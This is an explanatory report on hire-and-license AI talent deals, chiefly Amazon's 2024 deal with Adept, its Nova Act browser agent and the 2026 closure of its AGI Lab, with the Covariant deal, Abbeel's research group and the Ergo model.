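# How acqui-hired AI teams fared: Amazon's AGI Lab and the other hire-and-license deals of 2024

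## How a hire-and-license deal works and how to judge its outcome

In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a startup's founders and much of its staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the startup, which stays a separate company under new management. In 2024 large technology companies used this structure to obtain teams that build artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March, and Amazon made one with Adept in June. In August, Google made one with Character.AI and Amazon made another with Covariant. Amazon closed the San Francisco lab it had built around the Adept team in July 2026, which raised the question of what the large companies had got for their money.

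Companies still use this structure. In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that the startup Poolside used to build its AI models, and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff (Dina, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, 2026). Two months later Nvidia was considering a similar deal with Reflection AI, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026). Reflection develops open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that others can run and modify them.

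These deals have several names. Hutchinson (2026), in a law article, lists "HALO" (for "hire and license out"), "reverse acquihire" and "pseudo-acquisition". Lehot, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, prefers "blitzhire". Here, "the buyer" means the large company, although it does not legally buy the startup, and "the remaining company" means the startup after the departures.

### From buying the company to hiring the team

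In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases a company's shares or assets, or merges with it, to get the whole business, including its products, customers, patents and staff. If it buys the shares, it also takes on the company's debts and lawsuits. The shareholders receive the price in the order the company's charter sets. A large enough deal must go through merger review, in which an authority checks whether the deal would harm competition, and the parties may have to wait for the result before they close.

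An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff rather than its products or customers. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, gave the first formal description of the practice, drawing on interviews with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, investors and lawyers. They also tried to explain why buyers make these deals when California law makes it easy for employees to change jobs, so a buyer could simply hire the engineers it wants. They attributed this mostly to Silicon Valley's norms and the threat of informal sanctions against people who break them, which push companies toward a deal that the startup's backers can accept. They predicted that a norm of returning the investors' money would develop.

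In many acqui-hires, the buyer still formally purchased the company or selected assets, and often shut down what was left. In Latham & Watkins' podcast *Demystifying the Tech Acquihire Wave*, Greg Roussel, a partner at the law firm, dates a change in this practice to about 2009. A client had bought a company over a single weekend, and the talks had been almost entirely about how to motivate and keep its key engineers. A week later the client wanted another team, from a startup that was running out of money and may not have had a product. Roussel asked why the client needed to buy the company at all. The lawyers instead wrote a "release and waiver", under which the buyer hires the team and pays the startup, and the startup gives up any claims over the hiring. Roussel says such a contract runs about seven pages, compared with 100 for a merger agreement.

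A hire-and-license deal applies that idea to valuable startups. The license and the payment for it are much larger, and the startup keeps operating.

| | Ordinary acquisition | Acqui-hire by purchase | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | The whole business | The team, plus the company or some assets | The team and a license |
| Old liabilities | Pass to the buyer with the company | Depend on what the buyer purchases | Mostly stay with the startup |
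| The startup afterwards | Part of the buyer | Often shut down | A separate company with new management |
| Investors' money | The sale price, in the order the charter sets | The sale price, often less than they put in | What the startup's board passes on from the fee |

### The deal step by step

The fullest public record of the paperwork is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The published version leaves out the sums, but journalists obtained several.

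The buyer first offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants, a group that Lehot puts at 20 to 70 percent of the workforce. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's employees had resigned one by one to accept individual offers, that the deal required no minimum number of acceptances, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft had a reason to stress this because it was arguing that it had hired people, not acquired a business. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reports that most of Inflection's 70 employees moved to Microsoft.

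The buyer also signs a license, usually a non-exclusive one, which means that the startup still owns the technology and may license it to others. Microsoft paid $620 million for the right to sell access to Inflection's model through its cloud service, as both companies confirmed for Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. Microsoft told the CMA that the license let the former Inflection staff use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Roussel describes the case that lawyers worry about, in which a buyer hires a team in a narrow field, and a competitor then buys the rest of the startup with all its patents and code and sues because the team is using its old know-how. The CMA doubted that such rights hold their value for long unless a skilled team keeps developing the technology, and if that is right, much of a license fee is in effect payment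 for the team.

In a separate waiver, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff. Fast Company puts the payment for the waiver at $33 million.

The startup now has the money, but its investors do not yet. In an acquisition, the startup's charter would normally require it to distribute the money to them. Lehot explains that a non-exclusive license typically does not count as a sale under the charter, so the board has to approve any payout. The fee is taxed as the startup's income, and the investors are taxed again on what they receive. Fast Company's source said that Inflection had promised investors $1.50 for each dollar they put into its first funding round and $1.10 for each dollar in the second. Microsoft's two payments totaled $653 million, which was not enough to repay everyone, since Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion,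 according to The Information. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a newsletter report on the deal, says that the startup would also use its own cash.

Employees who hold stock options in the startup are in a weaker position. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* points out that they often get nothing, because there is no acquisition to turn their options into money.

Those who move get new pay from the buyer, much of it in shares that vest. Promised shares or bonuses vest when they become the employee's own, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Kim, an economist who has studied startup acquisitions as a way of hiring, says vesting typically takes three to four years. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, received Microsoft stock that vests over ten years, according to Fast Company.

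Finally, the remaining company needs someone to run it. Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive on March 19, 2024, the day Microsoft announced the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged a credit line to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the newly hired staff for technical support during a transition. The leaders don't always leave. Poolside's three founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing a further $1 billion in the company.

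### Why each side agrees

The main attraction for the buyer is speed. Roussel describes teams that start work before the lawyers on an ordinary acquisition would have exchanged a second draft. The buyer can also avoid the startup's existing liabilities. Roussel cites a court ruling that a company did not inherit a startup's debts when it had hired the team but taken no assets or license. The ruling applies less clearly to a deal that includes a large license. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an essay in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, also lists certainty of closing as an advantage, since the parties avoid the waiting period that comes with merger review.

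The buyer may also have no use for the rest of the startup. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want a second chatbot, Inflection's users or another trademark, because it had already invested in its own assistant, Copilot. In the CMA's view, Microsoft could not easily have hired people one at a time and ended up with a team that had shared know-how and settled ways of working and could start on its products at once.

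These advantages must be worth a lot, because the structure incurs heavy taxes. Roussel calls it "very, very tax inefficient" for large sums. The startup's past losses may eliminate the tax in a small deal, and investors who only get their money back may owe nothing more, but neither is likely to help much in a billion-dollar deal.

Startups usually agree to these deals because of the cost of training frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time. A founder who joins a company like Amazon no longer has to raise the money for the next training run. Adept built AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as operating a web browser, with little supervision. It had raised $415 million by March 2023, but it found that it couldn't keep building its own models without raising more, and it explored a sale to several companies, including Meta,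 according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. Amazon then hired two thirds of its staff.

Investors agree to these deals because the alternative may be worse. Roussel points out that employees who want to leave will leave, and a startup without its team is hard to sell. Lehot recommends a modest return to investors, which also helps the buyer by lowering the risk of lawsuits and making the board more likely to agree. Inflection's backers did well compared with investors in ordinary acqui-hires, who often recover less than they invested, according to Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire Basics*. But the later investors' 10 percent gain was small for a company valued at $4 billion a year earlier.

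### What the buyer pays for a year of someone's work

In a hypothetical deal, a startup with 100 employees has raised $400 million from investors and spent nearly all of it. A buyer pays the startup a $300 million license fee and hires 60 of its employees, including the founders.

If the board distributes the whole fee, the investors get back 75 cents on the dollar before tax. If it holds back $60 million to run the remaining company, they get 60 cents. Startup investors are usually paid before employees, and the fee is less than they invested, so employees get nothing for their shares in the startup. The 60 who moved have new salaries and new shares to make up for that. If the new shares vest evenly over four years, someone who leaves after 18 months keeps three eighths of them. The other 40 still have their old jobs for now and hold options in a company that has lost its founders.

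A useful measure for the buyer is the cost per person-year, which is the license fee divided by the total number of years the hires stay. If the 60 hires stay 18 months on average, the buyer gets 90 person-years of work at about $3.3 million each, not counting salaries and new shares. The figure falls to $1.7 million if they stay three years on average and rises to $5 million if they stay one. Vesting only partly protects the buyer against early departures, because an employee who quits forfeits unvested shares but the buyer has already paid the license fee.

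The measure is crude. It attributes the whole fee to the people and none to the license, which badly overstates the price of the people when the technology matters. Nvidia's $6 billion comes to $55 million for each of the 109 job offers at Poolside, but some of that presumably pays for the software. The measure also treats everyone alike. Roussel warns against any flat price per engineer, since being able to hire one person may be worth $100 million to a buyer and being able to hire another may be worth half a million. And person-years keep accumulating while part of the team is still at work, so the final figure can't be higher than today's.

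### Six yardsticks

Cost per person-year covers price and length of stay, and says nothing about what people did with their time. A fuller judgment needs six yardsticks:

- Retention, the share of hired staff still at the buyer after a given time.
- Products shipped: what the team released to customers, and whether it lasted.
- The team's part in the buyer's main model, as opposed to side projects.
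- Price, in total and per person-year.
- The fate of the remaining company, including its staff and its users.
- Keeping talent from rivals, whatever the team goes on to build.

Some of these matter to competition authorities too. In a law review comment, Fridman (2026) proposes that regulators look at a deal's dollar value, how many people move, and how the startup's operations change afterwards.

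A deal can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Retention may be high even when the team releases nothing, because people with unvested shares have a reason to stay on a failing project. If a founder fixes a weak model in a year and then leaves, the deal has failed on retention but may still have been a bargain. A team can also release a well-liked product that has no bearing on the buyer's main model. The payout to investors that makes a deal acceptable can leave the remaining company short of money, because the company can't spend what the board sends to investors.

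Keeping talent from rivals, which economists call talent hoarding, is the hardest aim to observe because it depends on where people would have worked otherwise. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a paper on the practice, looks at startups that are not potential competitors of the buyers, which separates the effect of moving people from that of removing a competing product. If a buyer wanted to keep talent from rivals, a lab that closed without a successful product could still have been worth its price, provided its people did not then join a rival.

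## Amazon and Adept: from the 2024 deal to the closed lab

Adept was a San Francisco startup that built AI agents for office work. David Luan founded it in 2022 with colleagues from Google and OpenAI, and ran it until he left for Amazon in 2024. Before Adept, he led the deep-learning company Dextro and directed AI research at Axon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. He then ran research and engineering at OpenAI for three years, when it was developing the first GPT models, and led Google's work on large language models.

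With that record, he could raise money quickly. Adept raised most of its $415 million in a single round in March 2023, led by General Catalyst and Spark Capital, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. The round reportedly valued the year-old company at $1 billion.

### An agent that works through the screen

Adept's software took an instruction in ordinary English and carried it out in the programs an employee already used. In an example from *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a recruiter could ask for promising candidates on LinkedIn, and the software would find them and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database. Companies can already automate such jobs when both programs let other software connect to them. An agent that works through the screen doesn't need such a connection, so in principle it can operate any program that a person can.

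To do this, the model has to read a screen and find the right button or field. Adept trained its own models for the purpose and released a smaller one, Fuyu-8B, for researchers to adapt. Many models that accept images use a separate network, called an image encoder, to convert the picture into a form the language model can process. Fuyu-8B had no image encoder, according to the developer site AI Engineer. It cut the picture into patches, converted each patch with one simple mathematical step (a linear projection), and fed the results to the language model in order, like words in a sentence. A marker at the end of each row of patches showed where the next row began. This let the model handle pictures of different resolutions without a separate training stage for each, which is useful because screens come in many sizes.

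Adept never turned this work into a successful commercial product, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). It had planned to release a full agent in 2024 while also trying to build general intelligence. It wrote in a blog post that pursuing both goals would have kept it busy with fundraising. Besides Meta, Adept held talks with Microsoft, which already owned a stake in it. Garfinkle and Goldman reported the Microsoft talks in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (2024), ten days before Amazon announced its deal.

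Luan later defended the decision to join Amazon, calling it "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to gather a critical mass of talent and computing power, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*.

### The terms of June 2024

On June 28, 2024, Adept announced that Luan and four other co-founders (Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot) were leaving for Amazon. According to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024), Amazon was trying to counter a perception that it was behind in AI. The five joined Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization, which built the company's large AI models. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people at almost any intellectual task.

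Rohit Prasad, who ran that division, described the arrangements in a memo that Amazon gave to GeekWire. Luan reported to Prasad and led a group named AGI Autonomy, which included most of the hires. He also took over Amazon's existing Automations team. A few product designers went to the devices division. The non-exclusive license covered Adept's agent technology, its models for text and images, and a few datasets. Prasad expected the license to speed up Amazon's plans for agents that automate work in software.

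The number of people who moved is less certain. A letter from three US senators, published by Senator Wyden's office (2024), cites a report that close to 66 percent of Adept's employees went to Amazon. Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 people would stay at Adept. If those 20 were the remaining third, Adept had about 60 employees and about 40 of them moved. LinkedIn showed around 100 employees, but its counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

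Amazon did not disclose the fee. The most detailed account, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024), cites people briefed on the deal and reports that Adept was to receive about $25 million and its investors were to recover roughly the $414 million they had put in. *About Those "Hackquisitions"*, a June 2026 essay by M.G. Siegler, puts the price of the deal at $330 million. The payments to Adept and its investors total about $439 million, so the two reports are compatible if Adept still had about $110 million in the bank. Neither report confirms this, so the reported $330 million may be off by a wide margin.

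The investors got back almost exactly what they had put in, which fits the norm that Coyle and Polsky predicted in 2013. Albergotti reports that the founders didn't want their backers to lose money and that Luan oversaw the process. Founders who may start another company have an obvious reason to protect their investors. In Albergotti's view, the investors weren't pleased, because venture funds need a few very large gains to cover their many losses.

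Albergotti also argues that Amazon wanted only the people and had little use for Adept's sales business or its models, which would soon be out of date. That is probably right about the models, but the methods behind them were worth more. When Luan left Amazon, he wrote that his team had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept", and the license gave Amazon a clear right to use those methods.

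Adept continued with about 20 people under Zach Brock, previously its head of engineering, while Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. It gave up on general intelligence and planned to sell agents to businesses, using the models it already had. The $25 million was enough to pay a staff of that size for a few years, but not to fund new frontier models. Albergotti thought Adept might still build a smaller business on open-source models. It is unclear what Adept did after that.

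### The AGI Lab

In December 2024, Amazon put Luan in charge of a new San Francisco research group, the AGI Lab. The company paired him with Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of Covariant, according to *Tech giants forge strategic partnerships to secure talent and technology without acquisitions*. The Adept hires formed the core of the lab, which also had people in Boston. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, according to The Information.

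The lab aimed to advance research toward general intelligence and to build agents that were useful in practice. Luan told GeekWire that "agents are the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". Language models could already answer questions and write text, but they were much less reliable at tasks with many steps, and Luan's team wanted to fix that. Businesses would pay for an agent that could reliably fill in forms or test a website, even if general intelligence was still a long way off.

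The two aims can also conflict. A team that supports paying customers has less time for research that may take years, and a research group with no product is easy to cut when budgets tighten. The lab took on both aims, and its first major release was a product for developers.

### How Nova Act works

That release was Nova Act, a model and a set of developer tools for building agents that work in a web browser. The name comes from Nova, Amazon's family of in-house AI models.

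A browser agent works in a loop. The software captures the current web page, the model decides on the next action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field, and the software performs it. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. With Nova Act, a developer writes a script that splits the task into short instructions in plain English and can mix them with ordinary code. The developer can check the result of each instruction before the agent starts the next.

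Small errors add up quickly in a loop like this. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the task in 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of its attempts. To finish 90 percent of the time, it has to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time. An agent can look impressive in a short demonstration and still be too unreliable for a company to leave running unattended.

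In his farewell post, which CRN quotes, Luan wrote that Nova Act's training drew on expanded versions of the methods the team had developed at Adept and on new research in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Web tasks suit this method because a program can often check the outcome, for example whether the shopping cart holds the right item. Developers usually train agents on copies of websites, since thousands of attempts on a live site would place real orders and might get the agent blocked.

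### From preview to general release

Amazon unveiled Nova Act in March 2025, nine months after it hired the team, and made it generally available that December at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The team went from a signed deal to a supported cloud service in under a year and a half, which was fast for a large company, and Luan was proud of the pace.

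In its press release for the launch (2025), Amazon claimed 90 percent reliability on browser workflows that early customers had built. By the arithmetic above, that is a demanding standard for a long task. But the figure is Amazon's own, and the customers had presumably made some adjustments to get their workflows to run well. The figure doesn't show how often Nova Act would succeed at a new task on an unfamiliar website.

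Luan wrote in February 2026 that Nova Act had reached the top of REALBench, a leaderboard that tests agents on replicas of popular websites, and that this was satisfying "as the underdog". The ranking is some evidence that Amazon's small team was competitive with much larger labs on this kind of task, at least for a while. Such rankings change often, and scores on replicas may not carry over to live sites, whose layouts change and whose operators try to block automated visitors.

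The evidence of use is thinner. Luan named three customers: the car rental company Hertz, the password manager 1Password, and Amazon's own online store. In July 2026, after Amazon had decided to close the lab, GeekWire reported that customers were still using Nova Act. So the product had real users, but two named outside customers don't show that it was a successful business. Showing that would take figures for paying customers or revenue.

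### Who left, and when

Three of the five co-founders had left by the time Nova Act was generally available. GeekWire traced them through their LinkedIn profiles in February 2026, when Luan announced he was leaving too.

| Hire from Adept | Time at Amazon | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen, co-founder | Four months | Principal research scientist at Databricks |
| Augustus Odena, co-founder | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
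| Maxwell Nye, co-founder | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan, co-founder and chief executive | About 20 months | Leaving for "something new" |
| Kelsey Szot, co-founder | Still there | AGI team at Amazon |
| Bryan Silverthorn, director of applied science | Still there | Leading research on training agent models at Amazon |

Elsen's four months would have ended before Amazon set up the lab. Odena and Nye were still there for the preview but left well before the general release. By the time Luan left, the five co-founders had worked at Amazon for a combined total of less than six years. None of the four who quit stayed for the three to four years that Kim gives as a typical vesting period, so they probably gave up a good deal of unvested stock to leave.

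The rest of the team seems to have stayed longer. GeekWire reported in July 2026 that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had left, including Luan. If about 40 people moved in 2024, as many as two thirds of them may still have been at Amazon when it closed the lab. Both numbers are uncertain, and "more than a dozen" is only a minimum. Even so, the gap between the founders and everyone else is large, which makes sense because well-known founders can raise money or choose among employers more easily than most of their staff.

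The departures also weaken the case that the deal kept talent from Amazon's rivals. Meta had talked to Adept about a sale in 2024, and a year later it employed two of Adept's co-founders. Luan boasted that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". He was surely exaggerating, but if he was even partly right, other companies soon benefited from the team Amazon had paid to bring together, and the deal at most delayed them.

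Luan said little about his own plans. He wrote that he had turned down chances to take on more areas at Amazon because AGI was so close that he wanted to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He added that he had a bet on what would come next but didn't reveal it.

### New leadership and a larger bet on Anthropic

Two months before Luan left, Amazon changed the leadership above him. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had set up the AGI organization in 2023 under Prasad, who had long worked on the voice assistant Alexa. On December 17, 2025, Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) described the news as something of a surprise, because Prasad had recently discussed the newest Nova models at re:Invent. But Fortune had been reporting for more than a year that Amazon's work on Alexa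 and its AI models had fallen behind. Employees told the magazine that a shortage of suitable data was part of the problem.

Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years, took over. He already ran its work on custom chips and quantum computing, and Amazon added the AGI organization to his responsibilities. Luan lost the executive who had hired him and got a new boss with a different set of duties and, as it turned out, a different plan. Luan never gave this change as a reason for leaving, and he wrote that the team would be in great hands with DeSantis.

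In a June 2026 interview with CNBC, DeSantis conceded that the Amazon models he had inherited were not at the frontier for the largest and most demanding tasks, according to *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on CNBC and Reuters. He wanted Amazon to build one of the most capable models on the market.

Meanwhile, Amazon could offer its customers frontier models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which it had invested up to $8 billion. It sells access to Claude through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and said it might add $20 billion over time, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The new $5 billion is about 15 times the reported price of the Adept deal. Anthropic also agreed to favor Amazon's Trainium chips for training Claude,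 so Amazon can earn money from Claude as an investor, a cloud provider and a chip maker.

This arrangement made a weak in-house model less damaging. If Nova fell short, AWS customers could use Claude and still pay Amazon for the computing. But the arrangement also made Amazon dependent on Anthropic, which it did not control, so Amazon had a reason to keep building its own models. The senators had already seen a conflict of interest in July 2024, when they pointed out that Adept had been competing with Anthropic to build large, general-purpose models. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the deal, and the agency sent Amazon questions about it.

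### July 2026

The job cuts came first, with Reuters reporting on July 22, 2026 that Amazon was cutting jobs in its AGI group, the latest in a series of smaller reductions since a much larger one in January (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*). Amazon confirmed the cuts the same day, and a spokesperson said that large AI models remained one of the most important things the company was working on and that it was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". Amazon offered US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, followed by severance, but would not say how many people were affected (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*).

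Most of what is known about the affected teams comes from employees' posts online. According to these posts, the cuts affected groups under two vice presidents, Adeeb Shanaa and Vishal Sharma, who were responsible for AGI data services and AGI information. Others who lost their jobs had worked on customizing models for customers and on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. If the posts are accurate, the cuts went well beyond the Adept team.

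Later that week, The Information reported that Amazon was closing the AGI Lab. Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing the San Francisco site as part of the layoffs. It said its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel and affected employees could look for other roles at the company. The lab had lasted about 19 months. It isn't clear how many of its staff found other jobs at Amazon, or whether Szot and Silverthorn were among them.

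The third piece of news relies more on anonymous sources. On July 28, Business Insider reported that Amazon was phasing out most of its flagship Nova models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) lists four of them: the high-end model Premier, the multimedia model Omni, the video generator Reel, and the image generator Canvas. Employees said these were now in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon would support them for existing customers but do little further work on them. Amazon had presented its newest Omni model at re:Invent less than eight months earlier.

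Amazon did not accept this description, but it didn't deny the substance. In a statement to PYMNTS, reported in *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026), it said that it continued to invest in and support Nova, adjusts its range of models to customers' needs, and gives customers a path to newer models. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) adds firmer evidence by reporting that several Nova models were approaching end-of-life deadlines on Bedrock. A company might retire old versions routinely, so the deadlines don't prove the whole report, but together with the job cuts and the new research group, they make it credible.

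According to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI*, a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, Amazon kept supporting Nova Act, the smaller models Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, and Nova Forge, a service that lets companies build their own versions of Nova. The same account describes DeSantis's plan to concentrate engineers and computing power on a few competitive models instead of maintaining a large range. The new priority was a flagship model from Abbeel's group, due at re:Invent that fall.

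### What the closure says about the team

Amazon had given up a wide range of models and a separate agent lab and put its effort into one project, but it continued its frontier research. Some commentators read the changes as surrender. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* concluded that Amazon had stopped trying to build the most capable AI itself and would concentrate on selling AI to businesses. The evidence didn't support that even at the time, because Amazon had confirmed in the same week that its frontier research would go on. In December 2026 Abbeel's group released a new model, Ergo, and Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, took the announcements at that year's re:Invent as a sign that Amazon still wanted to be more than a provider of infrastructure.

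That makes the closure a poor measure of the Adept team's work. The models that Amazon set aside generated text, images and video, whereas Luan's team was responsible for agents, and Amazon kept supporting its main product, Nova Act. Amazon would have had little reason to keep selling Nova Act if it had closed the lab because the product failed. More likely, DeSantis didn't want a separate research site once its leader had left and he needed the engineers and computing power elsewhere.

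The outcome was still disappointing for a deal that Prasad had presented as a significant help toward AGI. When Amazon concentrated its resources on one frontier model, none of Adept's founders was in charge of it, and four of the five had left the company. They had contributed a browser agent and the methods used to train it. Those methods may have helped later models, since Silverthorn was still leading research on training agents in February 2026, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much.

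Amazon paid a high price for that result. Counting the whole reported fee of $330 million as payment for people, Amazon would have paid about $4 million per person-year if all of the estimated 40 hires had stayed until the lab closed, 25 months after the deal. More than a dozen left sooner. If they stayed for a year on average, the figure is closer to $5 million. The person Amazon had most wanted stayed for less than two years.

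## Amazon and Covariant: the hired founder who took over frontier research

Pieter Abbeel, whose research group survived when Amazon closed the AGI Lab, originally joined the company to work on warehouse robots. He came through Amazon's second hire-and-license deal of 2024, with Covariant, a Bay Area startup he had co-founded. He is a professor at UC Berkeley and a former OpenAI researcher.

Covariant built AI models for robots that handle goods in warehouses. A factory robot can repeat one programmed movement on identical parts, but a warehouse robot may have to pick a soft toy, a glass jar and a plastic bag out of the same bin. Programming each case by hand is impractical, so Covariant trained general models that could recognize objects and choose actions. In March 2024 it released one called RFM-1. A worker could give a robot running RFM-1 a command in words or pictures, and the model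 could also answer questions, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*.

### The deal of August 2024

Amazon announced the deal late on Friday, August 30, 2024, before a US holiday weekend. It hired Abbeel, Covariant's chief executive Peter Chen, their co-founder Rocky Duan, and about a quarter of the staff, GeekWire reported. They joined Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics, the division that runs the machinery in Amazon's warehouses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024). Amazon said it had received a non-exclusive license to Covariant's robotic models and praised the team's understanding of warehouse automation.

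The license probably mattered more here than in the Adept deal. Amazon already had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses, so even a small improvement in how they handled goods could be worth a lot. The founders gained access to data. Sacra's *Amazon Internalizing Robotics Intelligence* argues that every successful pick, miss and retry in Amazon's warehouses can help train better models, and that few independent labs can collect as much from pilot projects. The argument is good for robots that pick things up, but many of Amazon's machines only move shelves and carts, and their data would be of little use for training a model to grasp.

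The companies did not disclose the price. The $380 million figure comes from a whistleblower's complaint to regulators, which The Washington Post obtained in 2025. The whistleblower argued that Amazon had illegally disguised an acquisition that the authorities would have blocked, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025). A second account of the Post's report, *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, adds that the price was above $119.5 million, the threshold for notifying the authorities of a merger in advance, as companies normally must. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, and Amazon said the deal was legal.

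The complaint also alleged that the contract limited Covariant's ability to sell its technology to other companies, leaving it a "zombie" with poor prospects. This charge is more serious than the one about notification because, if true, it means the license was non-exclusive in name only. The contract is not public.

If the reported prices are right, Amazon paid more for Covariant than for Adept ($380 million compared with $330 million) but hired a smaller share of the staff (a quarter compared with two thirds). So either it valued Covariant's license more highly, or it was paying mainly for a few people.

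### What became of the robots and the startup

According to Michel (2024), in *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*, Ted Stinson and Tianhao Zhang took over Covariant, which presented the deal as a way to improve its business position. The deal left Covariant in better shape than Adept, with about three quarters of its employees and software that already worked in warehouses. But it had lost its best-known researchers in a field where models go out of date quickly, and Amazon now had the right to use everything it had built. It is unclear how the company has done since.

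The Covariant team's effect on Amazon's own robots is also hard to establish. Amazon now has more than one million robots, according to Sacra, but it was adding them long before it hired the team, so the total is weak evidence of the team's effect. Better evidence would be the share of items that robots pick without human help, or the number of failed grasps per thousand, before and after Amazon adopted the licensed models. No such figures appear to be public, so there is no good evidence on whether the deal achieved its purpose of improving Amazon's robots.

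### How Abbeel came to lead frontier research

Abbeel moved toward language models within months. In December 2024 Amazon paired him with Adept's David Luan at the new AGI Lab. A year later, Andy Jassy replaced Rohit Prasad with Peter DeSantis and put Abbeel in charge of research on frontier models.

Abbeel's experience in robotics is relevant to this job. Covariant's RFM-1 already combined language, images and actions in one model, and Abbeel had spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, a method used to train both robots and AI agents. An agent that repairs software has to act, check the result and correct its mistakes, as a robot does when it drops a box.

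The group, Frontier Model Research, formed at the start of 2026. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon assembled it under DeSantis about 11 months before its first release. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, that the work was a new "production line" for models.

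Abbeel's group kept its resources when the AGI Lab closed, partly because Abbeel, unlike Luan, was still at Amazon, and partly because the group was building the one model DeSantis had decided to concentrate on.

### Ergo

The group's first public result was Ergo, a language model for coding and other long office tasks, which DeSantis presented at re:Invent on December 1, 2026. It is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself, and its license permits commercial use.

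Ergo is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks of which only a few work at a time. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (numbers set during training) but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5 percent, for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Each token therefore takes much less computation than in a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. But the whole model must still be held in memory, and even with each parameter compressed to four bits, it takes up about 550 gigabytes, far more than fits on one ordinary graphics card. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) therefore predicts that few businesses will find it easy to run on their own premises.

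Most will rent it instead. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that the model reads and $3 per million that it writes. Text that the model has recently processed and can reuse costs only $0.03 per million tokens, according to 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, a Chinese report on the launch. The lower price matters for agents, which go over the same material at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and needs the same 100,000 tokens of code and instructions each time would read 5 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $5 at the full price, but about 25 cents with the reduced price applied after the first step.

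Speed was the other selling point. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of comparable models. A version called Ergo Turbo reaches 2,200 by splitting the work between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and a new chip with very fast built-in memory generates the answer, which mostly requires reading the model's weights repeatedly. At these speeds, Ergo's longest possible answer, 128,000 tokens, would take about five minutes in the standard version and one minute in Turbo. At launch, Amazon offered Turbo only as a limited preview and had not set a price, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

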